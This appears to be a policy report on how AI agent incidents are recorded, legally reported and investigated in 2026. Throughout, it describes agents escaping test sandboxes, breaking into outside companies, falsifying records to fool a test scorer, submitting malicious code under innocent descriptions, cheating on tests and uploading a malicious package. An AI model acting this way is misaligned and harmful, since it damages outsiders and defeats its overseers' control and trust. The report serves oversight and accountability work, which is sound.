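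The guidelines recommend combining automatic alarms with reports from people. This recommendation is well supported. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But the guidelines apply only from a system's deployment to its retirement, so they would not have covered the tests in which the incidents of 2026 occurred. A laboratory could apply most of them before deployment with little change. Sidhu and colleagues also surveyed the published policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. OpenAI's policy cited a response plan but gave no operational details.

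The template assumes that reports go to an outside body, which numbers each incident and uses that number to link the initial, follow-up and final reports. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system observably did in one part of the form and list suspected causes in another. This would have separated Anthropic's account of what its models did from its July theory about what they believed.

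The template works less well for the invented company whose model logged in to a stranger's cloud storage. The engineer can enter the start date from the log and a detection date eleven days later. The options for the model's intended use include medical diagnosis and recruitment but not testing, so the engineer has to choose "other". The form has no field for the number of runs, whether the event was a near miss, or whether anybody has told the owner of the account. Reporters must give their first name and surname, so a report can be anonymous only if the receiving body removes them. Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point and report no trial of it. Trying it on a few real laboratory incidents would probably expose these problems quickly.

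### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, compiled 44 incidents in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Incidents did not have to cause harm to be included, so the collection covers conduct that most databases would leave out. The report used the incidents as part of its evidence in assessing whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without their developers' knowledge. METR had access to the companies' internal models and some private information.

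METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents, 24 of which came from public documents, mostly the long technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. METR found another 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Companies shared only two incidents privately, on condition of anonymity.

METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. The scores have four levels, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

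This is more useful to a laboratory than a list of harms, because it shows which safeguards would have been enough. One weakness is that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents within each level, although at least seven of the 44 involved that model. METR also found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but included only the most interesting, so the collection does not show how often agents cheat. METR warns that the companies may have had much worse incidents that they did not notice or report.

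### Why near misses stay in the laboratory

The two anonymous cases are few, given that four companies had agreed to cooperate. A laboratory that hasn't invited anyone in has even less reason to share. If an agent finds an open connection and leaves it alone, nobody outside the laboratory sees it, so a database has no complaint or news story to collect. For the event to be recorded, the laboratory would have to report it under its own name, even though it caused no harm.

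Customers might mistake a frank incident report for evidence that the laboratory is unusually careless, and describing an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. Staff may also not think of an incident as something to report. Testers who see agents cheat every week will tend to record another attempt as a test result, and may mention it months later in a technical paper, as ROME's developers did with their agent's cryptocurrency mining.

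Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to track such events systematically, which would at least create records to share.

Some laboratory incidents do become public. The AI Incident Database has an entry on an OpenAI research agent that reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during a test, with OpenAI as the only victim. The entry contains one report. The invented fish agent would probably not appear unless the museum complained publicly or a newspaper covered the incident.

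### What would make a database worth using

A laboratory planning a risky test wants to know what went wrong in similar tests elsewhere. Current databases lack the fields needed to answer this question: which safeguards were off, what the agent could reach, whether its task was possible, how many runs took place and how somebody noticed the problem. An engineer at a third company could have used a field for impossible tasks to quickly find what the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had in common, without reading several long reports.

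Each incident should keep one permanent number, and editors should add dated corrections to the original entry, with the reason for each. Enkrypt AI already promises never to change or reuse a number, and it redirects readers when it renames a record. The OECD could link its Hugging Face entries and mark the 31 July one as wrong. Software could suggest which entries belong together, but a person should approve each match.

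Confidential reporting matters most for near misses. MITRE's scheme lets organisations share incidents with a limited group, and NASA's aviation system goes further by destroying the record of the reporter's name. Details of an unreleased model can identify its developer even without a name, so the receiving body could withhold those details and publish only the general lesson, for example that a made-up target in a hacking test had the same name as a real company.

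People will stop reporting incidents if they get no response. NASA publishes lessons from pilots' reports in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*. Staff at an AI incident database could reply to each laboratory within days, saying whether others had reported the same fault and what they had done about it. The database would need enough staff who understand the tests.

Another risk of a confidential database is that a company could file a report, feel that it had done its duty, and never write to the person whose account its model had used. The body receiving the report should therefore ask in every case whether the people affected know, and keep the case open until they do.

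## What must be reported by law, to whom and how fast?

Reporting to any of these databases is voluntary. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some incidents to be reported to governments, but only by developers of the largest models. The three American laws also set the reporting threshold so high that nearly all the known incidents of 2026 fall below it. An institution whose agent has broken into a computer system is more likely to have to report it under older laws, especially those on personal data.

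### The AI-specific duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

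New York's RAISE Act allows less time. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The definitions in *Section 1420 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026) are almost identical to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses them too, and also allows 72 hours. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day.

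Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They send updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

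| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
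| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Are reports public? | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish them |
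| In force? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer has its offices. One bad incident could therefore require four reports on different schedules. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, but there is no such arrangement with Europe. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider the exchange of risk information across borders one of the clearest gaps in the countries they assessed.

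The state reports are short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. The reporting forms also include a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may send corrections later but doesn't have to explain the cause. None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

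Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could itself have used California's form. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Would OpenAI have had to report?

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, wrote on 27 July that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. The Illinois and New York laws were not yet in force. Bailey doesn't set out the legal argument for California, but we can compare the wording of its law with what OpenAI and the outside investigators have since published.

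An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control of a model, apply only if the event results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the agents injured nobody, so the loss-of-control description did not fit.

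The next description is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The agents' conduct fits the rest of the definition well, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm is enough once such a risk begins to materialise. That reading seems strained, because it is hard to see how a catastrophic risk could materialise without a catastrophe.

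Bailey's claim is weakest on the remaining description, which requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Greenblatt reports that agents falsified some of their records, apparently to get a cheat past the test's scorer. OpenAI ran the test, so deceiving the scorer means deceiving OpenAI, and a check against cheating is arguably one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that many agents were trying to fool a check it had never implemented, and it is unclear whether a model can subvert a control that doesn't exist. One agent also submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, but that deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

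The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI either. "This behavior" most naturally refers to the deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The company could answer that it had asked for hacking with the safeguards off, so agents could be expected to get around obstacles. That reading would exempt a great many incidents involving experimental systems, since testers often remove safeguards on purpose.

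OpenAI's best argument is about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, or by how much. The fact that hundreds of agents joined an attack on an outside company is fairly good evidence that a similar incident could do far more damage. But the agents were looking for clues to pass a test, and a company could reasonably argue that this is far from causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

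Bailey was therefore right about three of the descriptions and too confident about the fourth, though much of the evidence on deception came out after the article. A cautious lawyer might well have advised OpenAI to file, since the report is short and exempt from California's public records law. Because of that exemption, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary, which will not name companies.

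The deadline's starting point would have mattered as much as its length. If the California and New York laws had applied and their deadlines had run from 5 July, when OpenAI staff found the server takeover, California's 15 days would have ended on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. This is a good argument for the shorter deadline, although it assumes that the state office would have understood the report and acted on it.

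Most of the year's other incidents are easier to classify. Anthropic's models injured nobody, and the people they harmed were outsiders. The agent in AISI's test deceived the maintainer of a software project rather than its own developer. AISI would have had no duty to report anyway, because these laws apply to whoever trained the model. If a qualifying incident during AISI's test had involved one of their models, Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to report it, but would have depended on AISI to tell them about it.

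### A wider definition that New York dropped

The version that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was much broader. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Such events counted if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would have fitted this definition far more easily, without anyone having to show that an agent deceived OpenAI.

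Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed those amendments, which brought the act into line with California's, on 27 March 2026. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April 2026.

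Hochul's objection was reasonable. Agents often do things nobody asked for, such as cheating on tests, and reports of every case would overwhelm a small state office. But the legislature could have narrowed the definition without requiring injury, a billion dollars of damage or deception of the developer. A duty to report whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission would be easier to apply than the current definition, and would have covered the break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

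The state laws can also create reporting duties indirectly. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, which includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that broke a promise in its framework to report every containment failure could face a penalty, even if the failure fell below the statutory threshold. Illinois does not require the framework or a yearly outside audit until 2028.

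Only these large developers face penalties for failing to report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amending bill, and the Illinois act both set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to face these penalties, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the penalty probably matters less than the embarrassment of being sued by the state.

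### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal tests?

The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to property and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI's agents copied private data, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the incident could qualify without any injury if the data concerned people there. Under the code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, counting from the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face.

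However, the act may not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies and that the cases raised the question of whether the act applied.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name the companies in public. She told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the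 most advanced models around the world and covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Some lawyers argue that the exclusion covers both companies' incidents because they happened during testing. This argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal prototype, which the company never meant to release. It is weaker for the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that joined the attack, if that model was already on the European market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase is aimed at deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

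On the other reading, the break-ins are evidence of poor risk management. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and its recitals, which courts use to interpret it, refer to measures throughout a model's lifecycle. A developer that can't keep a test model off the internet may also be assessing its released models badly.

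The lawyers' reading seems to fit the act's text better for unreleased models. The Commission's reading makes more sense of the act's purpose, since a model can do great damage before anybody sells it. But recitals can't override an express exclusion, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on the companies' duties for models already on the market. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations in the EU.

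As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that investigations could open that month or slip to January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales only since 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies may well dispute whether it can fine them for what happened in July, though the duties had applied for almost a year by then.

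### Laws that were not written for AI

Under data protection law, the duty to report a breach depends less on why it happened. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation responsible for personal data to notify its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Breaches include the loss or alteration of data as well as theft, so an AI agent that deletes customers' records may cause one without copying anything. Every American state has its own breach notification law, and California's generally gives businesses 30 days to tell the residents affected.

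These duties fall mainly on whoever was responsible for the data, usually the agent's victim. After one of Anthropic's models broke into an organisation's database, that organisation would have had to decide whom to notify, although Anthropic held the best record of what the model had taken. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the party that caused the harm may not check its records unless prompted from outside. Until that party checks, the victim may not know that it has a duty. A laboratory's first message to a victim should therefore include the times of access and whatever the laboratory knows about the data its model read, copied or deleted.

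The laboratory may also acquire duties of its own. If an agent copies strangers' personal data to the laboratory's servers, the laboratory needs a lawful basis for storing it. Deleting the copies immediately would destroy evidence that the victim needs. The laboratory could instead restrict access to the copies and agree with the victim on when to delete them.

Computer-crime law gives people a reason to say less about incidents. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation. An engineer who believed that a sandbox was sealed did not intend the agent inside it to enter someone else's system, but this defence is weaker after a first incident because the engineer then knows what can happen. British law also makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer through an unauthorised act. Courts have not settled how such offences apply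 when an agent chooses the target itself. American law doesn't generally require people to report their own crimes, and victims can sue, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

Staying silent about an incident can harm other people. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and Bailey writes that many experts assumed a foreign government was testing its defences. If OpenAI had kept quiet, officials could have wasted a lot of time on that theory or acted on it.

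Contracts can fill some of the gap. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing contractors and sandbox platforms require notice of an incident that starts in the supplier's environment and reaches theirs. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident, but the companies have not said whether a contract required this. An outsider whose server an agent enters has no contract with the developer or the contractor, and would benefit only if those two had agreed which of them must contact outsiders. Insurance policies also commonly require prompt notice of events that could lead to a claim.

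Funders' reporting conditions mostly protect the funded project. US federal grant rules require recipients to tell the funding agency when they learn of problems that will materially impair the project's objectives. Some funders add duties for particular data. The National Institutes of Health, for example, requires researchers who use its controlled genetic data to report a security breach within 24 hours. An AI agent that leaked such data would therefore have to be reported faster than one that broke into another company.

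### Why universities mostly fall outside the AI laws

Few universities could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring note that only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A university that adapts another developer's very large model isn't covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

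New York and Illinois also define a "person" as a nongovernmental body, which appears to exclude state universities. New York's amending bill also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Illinois has no such exemption, so a private university there could in principle be covered. The EU's AI Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research.

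The remaining duties depend on what the agent affected. In the invented fish case, the university would have to notify its funder if the 600 false entries threatened the survey. If those entries included the names of people who had collected the fish, overwriting them might be a personal data breach, which the museum, not the university, would have to report within 72 hours. The 140 emails might break rules on unsolicited messages without being a personal data breach. Normally, nobody would have to report the case to the ethics board or the biosafety committee.

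The museum's terms for people with editing rights may require them to report mistakes. If the terms don't, the university might have no clear legal duty to tell the museum that its database is wrong. The university could still face a claim for the damage, and if it is a state university, a journalist might obtain its emails about the incident under a public records law. A frontier developer's report to California, New York or Illinois would be exempt from such a request.

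## Who should investigate, and how much should be published?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois require only a short, confidential description of a serious AI incident, which need not include the cause. The institution therefore still chooses who investigates and what to publish.

### From the team involved to a public body

The team that ran the agent usually understands it best. ROME's developers traced their agent's cryptocurrency mining using logs that an outsider might not have known to compare. But that team has the most to lose from an unfavorable finding. Staff from another part of the institution can be more frank. Anthropic's researchers overturned the company's July explanation of its break-ins, and the new explanation reflected worse on its models. But they were still judging their employer's product, and their employer decided what to publish.

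A company may also hire a security firm to assist its lawyers, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike. This brings in outside expertise, but the lawyers' job is to protect the company. In American lawsuits, a company can often withhold from its opponents whatever experts prepared for its lawyers. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with lawyers, investigators and insurers, found that lawyers often discourage investigators from putting findings in writing. An institution that wants others to learn from its incident needs a separate inquiry that it plans to publish.

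Outside researchers who take no fee are more independent, but a company can decline to invite them, whereas a public body with legal powers can investigate without an invitation. The United States has one such body for transport accidents and another for chemical accidents, but none for AI. Public status does not guarantee independence, though, since AISI investigated itself when its own test went wrong.

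### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of investigation by invitation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. Their only payment was the free computing credit they used for the analysis.

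OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the company's response. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model.

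OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version the team gave OpenAI had more than 100. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In response to its other comments, the investigators corrected errors and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. It is normal to let the subject of an inquiry comment on a draft, as misconduct inquiries do. Changes of emphasis are more worrying than corrections, because readers can't tell what the investigators originally stressed.

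The narrow scope is a bigger problem. The inquiry did not examine the agents' takeover of a computing cluster inside OpenAI, which happened after the end date. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra report that OpenAI chose that date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July, which is a fair boundary for a study of the attack. The inquiry also left out the on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the run continue. That decision fell within the dates, but the inquiry's seven questions were about agents.

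The investigators acknowledged that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. According to a footnote, these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions, though the team stands by its conclusions. In defence of the arrangement, the team says that OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions openly and kept supplying data. The team calls this an excellent precedent.

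The record partly supports this view. When the investigators noted gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and filled many of the gaps. The right to publish a limitation evidently gave the investigators some power, but it would have little effect on a company that doesn't mind looking secretive. The inquiry was reasonably independent in its analysis but much less so in its scope. It provides a great deal of information about what the agents did, but almost none about whether OpenAI handled them responsibly.

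### Longer access at Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for an investigation of its own four incidents are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend, and that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's terms did not allow, so it can look for a wider pattern. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. This permission may be as valuable as the extra weeks, given the later dispute at OpenAI over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR.

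METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Even if the eight weeks began as late as 30 September, they would have ended on 25 November, so the two have probably extended the work or are still settling the text. Outsiders can't judge whether the better terms improved the investigation until a report appears.

METR has meanwhile moved into Anthropic's offices on a longer-term basis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions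 but cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

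An embedded team could investigate incidents much faster because it would already know the systems and the people, and it might even see the first alert. But access doesn't guarantee good work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, commented that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have more power, because they work for a public authority that can order changes and a bank can't make them leave. However, they normally keep their findings confidential, while METR publishes its own.

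A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, and the two organisations were too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

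Gyges is right about authority. Social ties are harder to deal with, because many of the people able to investigate an AI agent have friends at the large laboratories. METR could keep staff with close personal ties off an inquiry and say publicly that it has done so. It has also shown that it can criticise a company that controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although under the older terms of that review Anthropic could have vetoed any of the text. They agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk was low.

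METR's most in-depth published work at Anthropic so far examined the speed of AI research, not an incident. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

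| METR's work | What METR could see | The company's control over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | At least 70 verbatim excerpts of reasoning; some details of training |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
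| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the strongest rights over the risk report review but cut nothing from it. This makes sense because a reviewer who has read only one finished report knows few secrets. Companies will have more reasons to cut what outsiders write as those outsiders get deeper access, so the rules on publication will matter more.

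### How accident boards work

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many serious accidents on roads, railways and water. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can inspect wreckage and records and subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine anyone, suspend a licence or order a repair. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days but may reject.

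An independent board would normally understand a manufacturer's equipment less well than the manufacturer does, so the board makes companies and unions "parties" to an investigation. Their engineers work under the board's investigators, and lawyers and insurers can't take part. The companies supply knowledge and may propose findings, but they don't write the report or decide when to release facts. In 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California, saying Tesla had released information the board hadn't yet checked. Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

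The board has also investigated an experimental AI system. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board published a preliminary report about two months later and reached its conclusions in November 2019. It found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately and supervising its drivers poorly. It also revealed that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Anyone else testing a self-driving car needed to know this, though an AI company might well call such a detail a trade secret. Prosecutors dealt with the driver separately.

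People who sue for damages after an accident cannot use the board's report on the probable cause as evidence, but they can generally use the facts that investigators collected. The rule therefore protects the analysis without preventing victims from making their case. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants, works in much the same way. It can compel people to provide evidence but cannot punish them, and there are similar limits on using its conclusions in court.

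But legal power doesn't guarantee speed. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, resisted the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas after the 2010 explosion, and an appeals court ruled for the board only in 2014. The board took until December 2022 to publish its final report on an April 2018 refinery explosion in Superior, Wisconsin. An AI company would have replaced the model under investigation several times in that period. A public board can also lose political support. In 2025 the White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board.

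### Would an AI board work?

The American government tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought officials together with experts from private companies to study major intrusions. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but it got the record corrected in at least one important case, a break-in to government email accounts hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the attackers obtained a signing key. It admitted to the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

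Anthropic withdrew its mistaken explanation within about two months, without a board pressing it to do so. Other companies may be less willing, as the Microsoft case suggests. But the Cyber Safety Review Board was not securely independent. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining intrusions into telephone companies. An AI board would need a basis in law, fixed terms for its members and the power to issue subpoenas.

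An advocacy article, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, calls for a stronger institution. It argues that the United States built an independent nuclear regulator, with power to inspect plants and see proprietary information, without waiting for a reactor to melt down. But part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, when a single commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The separate regulator did not open until 1975.

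A regulator also differs from an accident board because it can punish the people it questions. If one body did both jobs for AI, an engineer would have the same reason to keep quiet with it as the doctoral student in the invented fish case has with the dean. The law could give an AI board power to obtain evidence and leave penalties to the officials who enforce the reporting laws.

METR's proposals depend less on new institutions. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. In the OpenAI inquiry, investigators could do neither with the main model. Companies could grant this access now, but if it remains voluntary, those with more to hide are less likely to do so.

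A public board would need a legal right to the same access, and some powers that crash investigators rarely think about. It would need the power to stop a company from deleting versions of a model, and a secure computer large enough to run one. It would also need authority over contractors, because they may know things the company doesn't. For example, Irregular, which built the environment for Anthropic's tests, may know more than Anthropic about why the internet connection was open.

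AI incidents also cross borders easily. AISI's case involved a British institute, models from two American companies, and an open-source maintainer who could have been in any country. Under an international aviation agreement, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. To apply this rule to AI, governments would have to decide whether an incident happens where the model runs or where it does the damage. Choosing the place where the damage occurs seems fairer to victims, but most of the evidence is where the model runs.

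A national board would make sense only for the most serious cases. The fish agent's 600 false entries matter a great deal to one museum, but investigating them would be a poor use of federal investigators' time. The university could ask a researcher from elsewhere to lead a small inquiry and let the museum take part, as airlines do in crash investigations, since its curators are most likely to recognise a false entry.

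### Enough evidence to disagree

If a report gives only a verdict, readers have to decide whether to trust the investigator's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

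Her most practical argument is that AI companies mostly learn from each other through what they publish, because sharing detailed information privately is hard for legal and social reasons. Researchers at these companies have told her that they read each other's reports for help with problems such as monitoring, but she finds the reports seldom detailed enough. Publication also brings in scientists who gain less from fast AI development than company staff do. And it exposes weak investigators, since a friendly evaluator can't easily protect a company if it has to show the evidence.

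Cotra acknowledges that the Hugging Face report fell short of this ideal. It described its methods at length but left out the code and the instructions that the team gave its AI analysts. These would have helped readers, because the analysts did much of the reading and made several mistakes. Publishing the instructions probably wouldn't have harmed OpenAI unless they contained its confidential details.

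Anthropic took the unusual step of publishing the transcript of its worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, so that others could build on its analysis. Readers can therefore check Anthropic's interpretation, including its count of how often the model recognised signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also chose the incident that worried it most, though it could easily have found a more flattering one.

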